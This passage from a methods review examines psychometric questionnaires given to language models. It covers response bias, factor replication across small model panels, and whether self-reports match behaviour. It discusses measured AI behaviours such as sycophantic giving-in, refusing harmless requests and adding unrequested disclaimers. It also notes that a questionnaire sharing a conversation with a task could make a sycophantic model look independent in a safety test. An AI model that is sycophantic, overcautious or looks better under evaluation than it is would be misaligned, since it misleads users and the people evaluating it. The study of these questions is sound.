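|---|---|---|
| Agreeing makes a good impression | −.39 | −.41 |
| Describes something pleasant | −.32 | .03 |
| Concerns inner life | .23 | .23 |
| Describes observable behaviour | −.23 | −.09 |
| Expresses a belief about other people or the world | −.05 | .04 |
| Depends on human bodies or social life | −.03 | −.01 |

In the regression, only social desirability (p = .002) and inner-life content (p = .012) have clear effects. High-scoring models tend to agree more than others with unflattering statements and with statements about inner life. A uniform tendency to agree would not depend on either property. Social desirability has the larger estimate, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably (.16 to .65 for desirability, ignoring the sign, and .05 to .41 for inner life).

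Together, the six properties explain 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations. Response bias could account for much of the rest, but part of it must be noise because each item's correlation comes from at most 50 models answering once. The 22.1% also doesn't directly measure how much of the difference between models comes from each source. If bias raised every item's correlation by the same amount, it would explain none of the variation between items but could still account for most of the difference between models' scores.

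#### Answering as a typical human

The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models differ mainly in what they will claim about themselves, they should agree more when describing somebody else. They did agree more, and the typical variance between models fell by 61%. When the prompt instead asked for the model's own "functional analog" of each human state, the variance rose by about 20%.

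A fixed response bias should persist under any of these prompts, so the 61% drop is some evidence against it. But the question also has a clearer answer when it is about a typical human. Nearly everyone knows roughly how people respond to "I often feel lonely", and a model that can predict that response may be less likely to fall back on a response style. Social desirability could also fall, because saying that a typical person has faults doesn't reflect badly on the model.

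The five items on which disagreement fell most include reading with an inner voice, as the third interpretation predicts, but also being curious, being persistent and being liked. The follow-up study tested whether the size of an item's drop is a stable property of its content. The drops in the follow-up correlated with the original ones at .54 when the wording was identical, at .39 after paraphrasing, and at .11 for new items on the same themes, so they seem to depend largely on the particular sentences used.

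Plisiecki and colleagues emphasize another result more. They calculated a second score for each model, a weighted average of its answers that gives more weight to items where disagreement fell more under the human prompt. This score correlated with the first component at .864, which they present as evidence for the experiential reading. However, all the weights are positive and no items are reverse-scored. A model that rates everything highly would get a high score whatever the items were about, so response bias could produce the same correlation. An unweighted average of the same answers would be a useful comparison. If it also correlates with the component at about .86, the human-simulation weights add nothing.

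### Splitting the dimension in two

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* divides the common dimension into two 24-item scales. Scale A covers distress, loss of control and ambitions such as gaining power. Scale B covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Only four items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so (20 − 4)/24, or two thirds, of a model's response bias remains in its average score.

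Both scales concern inner life to a large extent, but agreeing with B makes a better impression than agreeing with A. Each reading of the common dimension therefore predicts a different relation between them:

- Models that differ mainly in response bias will score high on both scales or low on both.
- Models that differ mainly in social desirability will score high on one and low on the other.
- Models that differ mainly in claiming inner experience will again score high or low on both, even after the analyst removes response bias.

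Among the 183 models, A and B correlated at .36, but adjusting for an index of acquiescence reduced the correlation to .03. This suggests that response bias produced most of the overlap, and that neither social desirability nor claiming inner experience alone can explain the rest.

The researchers conclude that A and B reflect two separate training processes. A near-zero correlation is also what an equal mixture of the other two readings would produce. Let e be a model's willingness to claim inner experience and d its concern for making a good impression, and assume that the two are unrelated. Without response bias,

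A = e − d
B = e + d

and the covariance of A and B is the variance of e minus the variance of d. It is zero when the two vary equally, by the same logic as the comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A correlation of zero therefore can't decide whether A and B or e and d are the better description. The acquiescence index also contains only four items and probably removes only part of the bias. If the remaining bias is pushing the correlation up, its true value is below zero, and social desirability varies more than the willingness to claim experience.

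The strongest evidence for the third reading comes from comparing models' answers about themselves with their answers for a typical human. The follow-up retested 41 of the original 50 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter with the lowest A scores rated distress items at .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when simulating a human. For the quarter with the highest A scores, the figures were .54 and .58. A general tendency to disagree would have kept the first group's ratings low under both prompts. These models can evidently give higher ratings but don't when describing themselves. They may be avoiding claims about experience or claims that sound bad, and distress items can't distinguish between the two.

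### How instruction tuning changes scores

Zierahn and colleagues found that training base models to follow instructions systematically shifted their Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, an interview about earlier research, describes the resulting profile as more extraverted, conscientious and agreeable and less neurotic.

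The follow-up study has 67 pairs in which the same model answered before and after the later training. Scores on B, the scale for warmth and meaning, rose in 62 of them. The average increase across all pairs was .20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the average change was positive for all 11 organizations. Scores on A rose by only .04 on average, but organizations differed widely. One Qwen model's score fell from .47 to .08, while the score of a model from the previous Qwen generation rose.

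The format of the questions changed along with the training. Base models don't reliably follow chat formats, and in a pilot test one gave usable answers to only about 5% of items presented that way. The researchers therefore restricted base models to the numbers on the scale and let the trained models reply as they would in a chat. The increase of .20 combines the effects of training and format. In a test of measurement invariance, the items of B related to the scale similarly before and after training but those of A did not, so the comparison is safer for B.

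Larger trained models tended to have lower A scores (r = −.42), while base models showed no such pattern (r = .11). The result held within all 11 organizations, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the comparison was not planned in advance and still needs to be confirmed in another sample.

In a factor analysis, the consistency of a training effect across models matters more than its size. If training raised B by exactly .20 in every model, it would create no differences among the trained models for the analysis to detect. Uneven effects, such as those on A, do create such differences and could produce a factor.

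In a panel that mixes base and trained models, even a uniform shift from training can make unrelated traits correlate, because it separates the two groups. Suppose half the models are base models, two traits are unrelated within each half, and training raises both traits by two standard deviations. The traits will then correlate at .50 across the panel. To produce the .92 that Zierahn and colleagues report, training would have to raise both by almost seven standard deviations, so mixing alone is unlikely to explain their result.

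### Data that would separate the readings

The three readings make different predictions if the items vary in inner-life content and social desirability independently. These are invented statements, with the effect that each tendency would have on a model's answer:

| Statement | Tendency to agree | Wish to make a good impression | Willingness to claim experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel joy when I learn something | agree | agree | agree |
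| I feel envy when others succeed | agree | disagree | agree |
| I finish the tasks I start | agree | agree | no effect |
| I give careless answers | agree | disagree | no effect |
| I have a lot of gavagai | agree | no effect | no effect |

Each kind of statement would need many items, including reversed versions of the meaningful ones. The two statements about behaviour are especially important because existing scales such as A and B consist mostly of items about inner life. If models that deny envy also deny giving careless answers, they are probably trying to make a good impression. If they deny both envy and joy but answer the other statements normally, they are avoiding claims about experience.

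To find out where the differences come from, researchers would also need checkpoints from several stages of training, all answering in the same format. The follow-up had such checkpoints for the OLMo models. The largest changes in A came when the developer trained them on example answers, and later training on preferences and rewards refined those changes without reversing them.

Existing data could help test whether the first component reflects response bias. Plisiecki and colleagues included a questionnaire of eight statements about "gavagai", a made-up word, and 45 of their 50 models answered all eight. One could correlate each model's average agreement with these statements with its score on a first component calculated from the other 44 questionnaires. A strong correlation would favour response bias, since the statements contain nothing desirable or experiential to agree with. A weak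 correlation would be less informative, because a model that recognizes the word as nonsense may choose the midpoint here and still agree too readily with ordinary statements.

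## Whether a structure found in a few models would be found again

Researchers who run a factor analysis on 25 models usually want to know whether the same factors would appear in other models, but several common replication checks can't show this. Contreras's study is a useful example because it includes several of these checks and reports their results in detail.

### Five factors from 25 models

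Contreras wrote new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He started from 12 candidate dimensions, including hedging, warmth and sycophantic agreement, and wrote 20 items for each, about half of them reverse-keyed. The 25 models, from 17 developers, rated all 240 items 30 times.

He used runs 1–15 to find the factors and choose the items, and runs 16–30 to confirm the result. He weighted the 375 rows in each half so that every model counted once.

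He preregistered a plan to set the number of factors by parallel analysis. It suggested 19, which the repeated runs may have inflated, but he instead compared solutions with five to nine factors. He chose five because that solution kept the most items, agreed best between the two halves of the runs and was easy to interpret. He kept the 100 of 240 items that loaded at least .40 on their main factor and below .30 on the others.

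| Factor | What a high score is meant to indicate | Items | Alpha | Congruence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and builds rapport | 29 | .972 | .976 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgment | 26 | .974 | .973 |
| Guardedness | Refuses readily and signals caution | 16 | .936 | .968 |
| Boldness | Takes creative risks and commits to a view | 10 | .930 | .957 |
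| Verbosity | Adds background, caveats and offers of help | 19 | .940 | .961 |

The fit was poor. A confirmatory factor analysis of the 100 items on runs 16–30 had a CFI of .528, and a version that lets every item load on every factor had one of .646. The preregistered standard was above .90. Both versions met the standard for RMSEA, which is easier to meet when most items correlate weakly.

The low CFI is not strong evidence against the five factors. With only 25 models, many items correlate by chance. These correlations recur in every run because the models are the same, so across 375 rows they look like stable relations that the five factors fail to explain. Contreras also points out that CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows. With only the top four items per factor, it rose to .864 in the strict analysis and .943 in the flexible one. But even a good fit on runs 16–30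 wouldn't have shown that the factors exist in other models.

### The congruence coefficient

The last column of the table uses Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same items on two factors, it is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here are invented loadings from three samples:

| Item | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives extra context | .8 | .7 | .8 |
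| Opens with a preamble | .6 | .7 | .2 |
| Offers further help | .7 | .6 | .1 |
| Takes creative risks | .1 | .2 | .7 |

For samples 1 and 2, φ is 1.42 / √(1.50 × 1.38) = .99, and most researchers would call these the same factor. For samples 1 and 3, φ is .90 / √(1.50 × 1.18) = .68, even though the third factor combines context with creative risks and has little to do with preambles or offers of help.

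The coefficient is still fairly high because all the loadings are positive, so every item adds to the numerator. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, cite a set of positive loadings for which φ could not fall below .67, however the items were reshuffled. They report general agreement that values under .80 indicate different factors, but the wide range between .80 and 1 is ambiguous. The popular cutoff of .95 comes from comparing the coefficient with experts' judgments of whether two factors looked alike.

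The coefficient also does not depend on the overall size of the loadings. If every loading in a second sample were half as large as in the first, φ would be exactly 1, even though the factor would explain only a quarter as much variance.

### Splitting the runs

The two halves in Contreras's study contain the same 25 models, so the congruence of .957 or more between them is less impressive than it would be between two independent samples of models.

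Suppose that each model's typical answer to each of 240 items were drawn independently at random. One model might get a 2 for "I provide more context" and a 5 for "I take creative risks", and another a 4 and a 1. Each model's answers would then vary somewhat around its typical answers from run to run. There would be no general factors, because a new model would get new random numbers. But the 25 models would still have chance correlations between items, and a factor analysis would turn these into factors. Both halves of the runs would estimate the same 25 × 240 table of typical answers. As the number of runs grew, both estimates would converge on that table, so the loadings would converge too and φ would approach 1.

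With fifteen runs in each half, the models' average scores on an item should already correlate highly between the halves. The expected correlation is .94 if the item has an ICC of .5, and .99 if the ICC is .9.

Contreras notes that the near-perfect stability of factor scores across runs (.965 or higher) applies only to these 25 models, and that generalization to new models is a separate question. He addresses that question with the congruence between halves and a second analysis based on the models' averages, but neither includes a new model, so neither can test generalization.

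In the second analysis, congruence with the original solution was at least .990 for every factor, and 218 of the 240 items had the same main factor. Contreras considers this the best single safeguard against overfitting to this particular set of models. The check does rule out run-to-run noise as the source of the factors, but it can't detect overfitting to these 25 models, because averaging leaves all of them in the table, and the lottery example would pass it just as well.

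### Dropping one developer at a time

Contreras also removed each of the 17 developers' models in turn and repeated the factor analysis on the rest. This is a stricter check because it changes the set of models.

Factor analysis can describe the same factors from slightly different angles, so he first rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes rotation. This prevents a harmless change of angle from looking like a change in structure. The rotation also maximizes the congruence coefficient, as Lovik and colleagues note, so the results below are best cases.

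| Developer dropped | Models dropped | Lowest congruence | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | .611 | Verbosity |
| Anthropic | 3 | .806 | Guardedness |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | .839 | Boldness |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | .867 | Boldness |
| DeepSeek | 2 | .913 | Guardedness |
| Each of the other twelve | 1 | .915 to .996 | Varies |

In 13 of the 17 repetitions, all five factors had a congruence of at least .90. At least 90 of the 100 retained items kept their main factor every time.

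The high values are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the models are the same in both analyses. If two items are unrelated, their chance correlation in 25 models will correlate at √(24/25), or .98, with the one in 24 of those models. Removing OpenAI's four models lowers this figure to √(21/25), or .92. For two separate sets of models, it would be zero. So even factors made of chance correlations would largely survive the removal of one model.

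The low values are more informative. Without OpenAI's models, the Verbosity factor is no longer recognizably the same, probably because of GPT-5.4 Nano. Nano's Verbosity score is 3.72 standard deviations below the average, while OpenAI's other three models are slightly above average. The squared deviations of all 25 models add up to about 24, and Nano contributes 3.72², or 13.8, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation between models on the scale. When one model gives unusually low ratings to 19 items, those items will correlate even if they are only weakly related across the other 24 models.

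Removing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 changed Boldness noticeably, although Kimi's Boldness score is close to average. Contreras also reports the smallest canonical correlation between the old and new solutions, which doesn't depend on rotation. It measures how closely the two five-dimensional factor spaces match in the direction where they match worst. It was .59 without Kimi and .46 without OpenAI. The fifth dimension may be barely stronger than the sixth, so that removing a single model can change which of them is included in the solution.

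Contreras concludes that the structure is not an artifact of any one developer, but that removing 12–16% of the models disturbs it. With 25 models and 240 items, he does not claim that the five factors are independent of this pool. His reading of the results is fair, and more cautious than the abstract, where he calls the factors "replicable".

### How selecting items raises alpha

Contreras chose the 100 items for their high loadings, and items with high loadings on the same factor correlate with each other, so the alphas of .930 to .974 are not separate support for the factors. In *Alpha Inflation?*, Kopalle and Lehmann simulated the effect of keeping only the items that correlate highly. Alpha rose substantially, and rose more in small samples and when a smaller fraction of the items was kept.

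A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be here. Suppose that 25 independent models answer 240 completely unrelated items:

1. The largest noise eigenvalue is about 16.8. Divided by 240 items, this gives an average squared loading of .07, so a typical loading on the first component is about .26.
2. If the loadings are roughly normally distributed, 13% of them will be beyond ±.40. That is about 31 items.
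3. The loadings of those 31 items average about .52 in size. After the scorer reverses the negative ones, two items correlate at about .52 × .52 = .27.
4. Alpha is 31 × .27 / (1 + 30 × .27), or about .92.

A researcher could therefore select 31 items from pure noise and report excellent internal consistency. In a new set of models, the same 31 items would have an average correlation of zero.

Contreras recalculated the alphas using only runs 16–30, which had not been used to choose the items. They hardly changed (.931 to .972), and he took this to mean that selection had not inflated them. But the chance correlations are between the 25 models' typical answers, which are the same in both halves of the runs, so the noise items would pass this check too.

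The share of variance explained is no better as evidence. Contreras's five factors account for 31.2% of the variance in the 240 items, while the first five components of pure noise from 25 models would account for about 31%. Run-to-run variation lowers his figure, though, so this comparison slightly understates his result. With an average ICC of .8, the equivalent figure for noise would be about 25%.

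His items correlate more strongly than selected noise. The table compares the average correlation implied by each alpha with the .27 calculated above, and gives the alpha that the same number of noise items would have.

| Factor | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Alpha if the correlation were .27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | .54 | .91 |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | .59 | .91 |
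| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | .48 | .86 |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | .57 | .79 |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | .45 | .88 |

All five correlations are well above the noise figure of .27. They would still exceed it if, because related models resemble each other, the 25 models carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, which would raise the figure to about .30. Contreras also kept 100 items, whereas noise alone would produce only about 45 that met his two rules for loadings, or about nine per factor.

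So the answers of these 25 models contain more than chance correlations. What connects the items is less clear.

### Items that all count in the same direction

About half of the original items were reverse-keyed, but Contreras's published scoring key shows that, within each of the five scales, the selected items are all keyed in the same direction. Agreeing with any item raises the score on Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity, and lowers it on Responsiveness and Deference.

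The Responsiveness scale, for example, includes both of these statements:

- "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification."
- "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated", even when another approach seems better.

Two of the statements are close to opposites, yet a model scores higher on Responsiveness by disagreeing with both. A model also scores higher on Boldness by agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ and by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification. If the factors reflected only the content of the statements, such pairs should load in opposite directions.

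This pattern is further evidence against pure noise, which would make about half the items on each factor count in each direction. But it suggests that response bias accounts for much of the internal consistency. The average correlations of .45 to .59 are also close to the .61 that Meyer and colleagues found on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items. Contreras's BFI data from the same 25 models include a clear case, an extraversion scale whose alpha was .932 with only the forward-keyed items but .167 with all of them.

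Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have raised the alphas. He adds that the gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within the final scales, averaged across models, are at most 0.22 points. However, opposite biases in different models can cancel out in that average.

One general tendency to agree can't explain all five factors. It would make every pair of scales correlate strongly, but only three of the ten pairs do: Responsiveness with Boldness (−.63), Deference with Guardedness (−.64) and Responsiveness with Deference (.43). All three have the sign such a tendency would produce, but the other seven correlations are no larger than .28. Models may instead differ in how readily they endorse particular kinds of statement.

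Deference looks like an example. Its items mostly describe sensible behaviour, such as matching the length of a response to the complexity of the question, and are all reverse-scored. Deference scores run from 1.01 to 1.98, so the models' average answers before reversal were between 4.02 and 4.99. The scale therefore mainly separates models that answer "agree" from those that answer "strongly agree".

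A response style like this could easily appear in other models, so a successful replication would show that the factor is general but not that it measures the trait it is named after.

Using a different type of question can help show whether the scores depend on the statements. Contreras also wrote 60 scenarios about the same 12 candidate dimensions, in which the model chooses one of four responses to a user. Scores from the statements and the scenarios were practically unrelated (average correlation −.07). This may be partly because the scenario scores were unreliable, with only five scenarios per dimension. But if the statements measured broad tendencies, the two sets of scores should have agreed at least somewhat.

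### Tests with other models

The most direct test is to give the same 100 items to new models, score them with the existing key, and calculate alpha again. This needs no new factor analysis, so a small sample is enough. For example, if the true alpha of the 19 Verbosity items is .94, the observed alpha will fall between about .88 and .96 in 95% of samples of 25 new, independent models. If the items are unrelated, the range is about −1 to .4. Even a dozen new models would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

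It is harder to test whether the five factors appear again with the same items on each. A researcher could split these 25 models into groups of 12 and 13 and analyse each group separately. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .40 runs from −.23 to .79. Agreement between the groups would be good evidence of a general structure, but disagreement would be only weak evidence against one.

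Any such division should keep all of a developer's models in the same half. Otherwise GPT-5.4 could end up in one half and GPT-5.4 Mini in the other, and the results from the two halves might match only because these two models resemble each other.

Studies of human families have a similar problem. Lovik and colleagues had BFI answers from 7,533 people in 4,460 families. They randomly drew one person from each family, ran the factor analysis, and repeated this 1,000 times. The five factors were quite clear in most samples, but in 449 samples their order differed from that in the first sample, so the researchers had to match the factors before comparing them.

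Contreras's panel allows 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 selections with one model per developer, few enough to analyse them all. Each selection would contain 17 models, 13 of which would be the same every time because their developers have only one model in the panel. Analysing all 72 would show how much the factors depend on the choice among related models, but it wouldn't replace testing models from new developers.

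Researchers could also look for the factors in later generations of models. This is the most relevant test for anyone who wants to use the inventory in future, because Contreras collected the data in March and April 2026 and developers replace their models often. If the factors did not appear in later models, they might have been chance findings, or new training methods might have changed how models differ. Testing other models from early 2026 at the same time would help to separate these explanations. If the factors appeared in those models but not in later ones, training would be the more likely cause.

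#### Shuffling the models

Researchers can also see what a method produces from noise without collecting new data. For each item separately, they shuffle the model labels on the sets of answers. GPT-5.4's 30 answers to one item might go to Grok, and its 30 answers to the next item to Mistral. This removes any relations between items, as in the column-shuffling version of parallel analysis, which *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) credits to Buja and Eyuboglu in 1992.

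For an inventory, three details matter:

- All of a model's runs on an item must move together. Otherwise the noise level would be far too low.
- Both halves of the runs must use the same shuffle, so that they still describe the same 25 artificial models.
- The researcher must repeat the whole procedure on each shuffled table, including the choice of items.

After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher would know how many items usually stay in the scales by chance, how high those scales' alphas are and how well the two halves agree. If Contreras's congruence of .957 or more is typical of shuffled tables, it is not evidence of structure. The shuffles would also replace the rough figures of 31 items and .27 with exact ones for these models and loading rules.

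Shuffling breaks up the resemblance between models from the same developer, so real data can show stronger factors than the shuffled tables just because some models are related. It also removes response bias along with any traits, so it can't distinguish between them. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proves that, under certain conditions, parallel analysis by shuffling reliably picks out large components but not smaller ones. This probably matters little for Contreras's data, whose five factors are similar in size, from 8.0% of the variance for Responsiveness to 4.9% for Verbosity.

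## Whether inventory scores agree with behaviour

Even if the Verbosity factor from Contreras's study replicated perfectly in new models, high-scoring models might not write long answers. A developer could train a chatbot to call itself concise without shortening its answers. Its Verbosity score would then be highly reliable but useless for predicting how long its answers are.

Researchers can check whether inventory scores agree with behaviour by using a behavioural criterion, which measures the trait without asking the model about itself. This also helps with response bias, since a tendency to choose high numbers on a questionnaire doesn't change how many words a model writes.

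### 2,500 answers to everyday prompts

Contreras gave the 25 models 20 prompts, four per factor, and collected five answers per prompt from each model, for a total of 2,500 answers. The Verbosity prompts include a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, and the Guardedness prompts include a request for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence.

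A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers, giving 906 ratings in total. For each rating, they judged five statements, one per factor, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for." Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the 2,500 answers on the same statements, except that no model judged answers from its own developer's models.

The table shows the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% confidence intervals for the main comparison.

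| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .13 | .51 |

Human raters and judges agree fairly well, so the models behave differently in ways that observers notice. The models' self-report scores hardly match those differences. On guardedness, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score is about two standard deviations below average, but human raters put it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score is slightly below average, but raters put it almost two standard deviations above.

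### Correcting for noisy ratings

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. If the two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

The square root is the highest correlation that a researcher can expect to observe, even if the true correlation is 1.

To estimate the reliability of the human ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and compared the halves across models. For Verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of .31 and the self-report scores .994. These reliabilities limit the observable correlation to √(.994 × .31), or about .56. The observed correlation of .40 is about 71% of that limit, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is about .71.

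Applying the same correction to the confidence intervals gives:

| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Highest observable correlation | Corrected correlation | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .68 | .26 | −.31 to .67 |
| Deference | .31 | .55 | −.18 | −.99 to .42 |
| Guardedness | .62 | .78 | −.18 | −.63 to .21 |
| Boldness | .50 | .70 | .14 | −.47 to .67 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .56 | .71 | −.32 to above 1 |

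The corrected correlation for Verbosity is .71, but the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a perfect positive one. The reliability of .31 is also uncertain, because it too comes from 25 models. By a rough calculation, it could be anywhere from zero to .64. If it were .64, the corrected correlation would be .50.

Four of the five corrected correlation estimates remain close to zero, as Contreras emphasizes, but the intervals for Responsiveness and Boldness still include correlations above .6. His argument that the upper limit of .18 for the average rules out moderate agreement overall may be slightly too confident. Each correlation has a standard error of about .2, so if the five were independent, the interval for their average would be about −.09 to .27. After correction for noisy ratings, the upper end would be about .4.

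### Whether the ratings match the scales

The statements that raters judged match the names of the factors better than they match the items. For Deference, raters judged whether the AI "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment", but a model gets a high Deference score mostly by disagreeing with descriptions of sensible behaviour. Even if models described themselves with perfect accuracy, there would be little reason for these two measures to correlate. Verbosity has the closest match between statement and items, and the highest correlation with human ratings.

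Response bias is another possible reason for the low correlations, because all the items in each scale count in the same direction. In an earlier version of the study, Contreras scored the items in the direction he had written them, which would have cancelled more of the bias. With that scoring, guardedness correlated positively with human ratings, but the correlation disappeared when he corrected the scoring to follow the factor loadings. The earlier score was not a good measure of caution either, because it counted a personable style as guardedness.

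Contreras regards Guardedness as the most informative of the near-zero results because its human ratings were the most reliable. However, those ratings cover all 20 prompts, and a model that holds back on a question about litter boxes isn't necessarily being cautious. On the four prompts meant for Guardedness, self-reports and human ratings correlated at .35, with an interval of −.05 to .62. This is weak evidence of agreement because each model had only six to nine ratings on those prompts, but it is a reason not to treat the overall correlation of −.14 as settled.

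The word counts are better evidence of a gap between self-report and behaviour. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words per answer (interval −.23 to .47), and rater error can't explain that weak correlation. Human ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .44. The self-reports were somewhat better at predicting how often models offered further help (.35, interval .01 to .64), which several items cover directly.

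Contreras concludes that the gap between inventory scores and behaviour comes from language models' self-reports, not from the use of human trait vocabulary. His items rule out the vocabulary explanation because they describe things chatbots actually do, but response bias or the mismatch between the scales and the ratings could still explain the gap.

### When model judges agree with self-reports

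Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale was valid.

Part of the difference could come from noise, since humans rated 300 of the answers and the judges rated nearly all. But correcting for the unreliability of the human ratings raises the correlation only from .18 to .26. A direct test of the difference between the two correlations gave p = .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors.

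Contreras also tested whether a single underlying quality could explain all three measures. If a, b and c are the loadings of self-report, judges and humans on that quality, then self-report and humans correlate at ac. The other two correlations multiply to ab × bc, or ac × b², which can't be larger than ac because b is at most 1. So self-report and humans should correlate at no less than .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is .18, but the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single quality remains possible.

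The correlation between inventory scores and judges' ratings rose from .53 to .67 after controlling for answer length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain the agreement. Judges' ratings and self-reports may both reflect a learned idea of what a good assistant sounds like, as Contreras suggests. But a model scores high on Responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 items, so the judges may instead prefer models that more readily disagree with statements about themselves.

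### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared questionnaires with tasks closer to real use. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, with each item in its own conversation, and chose a matching task for each test:

- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
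- For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague, and GPT-4o scored which values the advice supported.

Reliability was mixed. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models changed their answers no more often than 150 human participants did. Changing the final punctuation of the prompt from a colon to a question mark usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

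The tests correlated with each other as they do in people. Sexism and racism correlated at .47, respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism (the view that women need men's protection) at .43, and concern for fairness and hostile sexism at −.37. Jung and colleagues say this confirms the expected relationships, but with 17 models all three 95% intervals include zero (the interval for .47 runs from about −.01 to .78). Even if the models had neither attitude, sexism and racism scores could also correlate because some models are more careful than others to reject offensive statements.

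Inventory scores agreed poorly with behaviour on the tasks. The correlations were at best weakly positive, and they were negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote a letter praising a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can hurt women's job prospects. Developers may have trained models to reject openly sexist statements without changing the subtler sexism in the letters they write.

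Model size could produce the negative correlation by itself, because within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test and to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. Small models may lack the information about American cities needed to distinguish rich neighbourhoods from poor ones, which would make their recommendations look fair. The correlation therefore doesn't show that low scores cause biased behaviour, or even reliably predict it. The comparison also covers only 16 models from four developers, excluding one that couldn't follow the task instructions.

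### Conditions in which self-reports predicted behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes the best case for self-reports, arguing that earlier studies asked the wrong questions. Even in people, broad traits such as extraversion rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour. Questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about a person's attitude and intention towards one particular action, correlate with behaviour at about .47.

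The researchers wrote such questions for four tasks and gave them to 11 models, along with the BFI:

- In a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over for a reward, at the risk of a penalty.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again.
- In a test of honesty, it states its confidence in a factual answer, then does so again on review.
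- In a test of implicit bias, it associates words with social groups.

Each task had questions about two policies, such as playing the card game cautiously or boldly. The researchers combined these with 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving 54 results per model. They correlated how strongly the model endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy. The questions and the task shared a conversation in one version and were in separate conversations in the other.

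| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

When the inventory and the behavioural tasks shared a conversation, the average correlation between scores and behaviour was .25. Without the implicit bias task it was .40, which is close to the human figure. Big Five scores were almost unrelated to behaviour, with correlations of at most .07 on the other three tasks.

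Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations shows why sycophancy scores agreed so well with behaviour. Several models almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion after answering questions about independent judgment, but gave in 75–100% of the time when those questions were not in the conversation. The questionnaire had acted as a mild instruction and changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A safety test that combined the questions and the task in one conversation could therefore make a sycophantic model look independent.

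Self-reported honesty agreed with behaviour better on average, but not in most models. Three models had correlations of .86 to .97 in separate conversations, while seven had correlations of .15 or less. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

#### What the 54 results per model can show

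This design produces high correlations more easily than it might seem. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 5 and its intention to defer at 1, and never gives in to the other opinion. Its behaviour then follows the first policy completely and the second not at all. The 54 results form two clusters of 27, and the correlation is 1. Self-report and behaviour really do match here, but the 54 results together show only one match.

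As a check, the researchers compared the two policies under matched settings to see whether larger differences in stated intention went with larger differences in behaviour. The correlation fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy but rose from .22 to .46 for the card game. The card game is therefore stronger evidence than its original correlation suggests, at least within a shared conversation. The check doesn't work for honesty, because its two policies are not opposites.

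The comparison with the Big Five Inventory (BFI) also favours the targeted questions, because they came in two opposing versions, which created variation within each model. The BFI had only one version, so a model's scores could vary only with the temperature, seed and system prompt. A model with perfectly stable traits would therefore have shown no correlation between its BFI scores and its behaviour.

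### Different comparisons, similar conclusions

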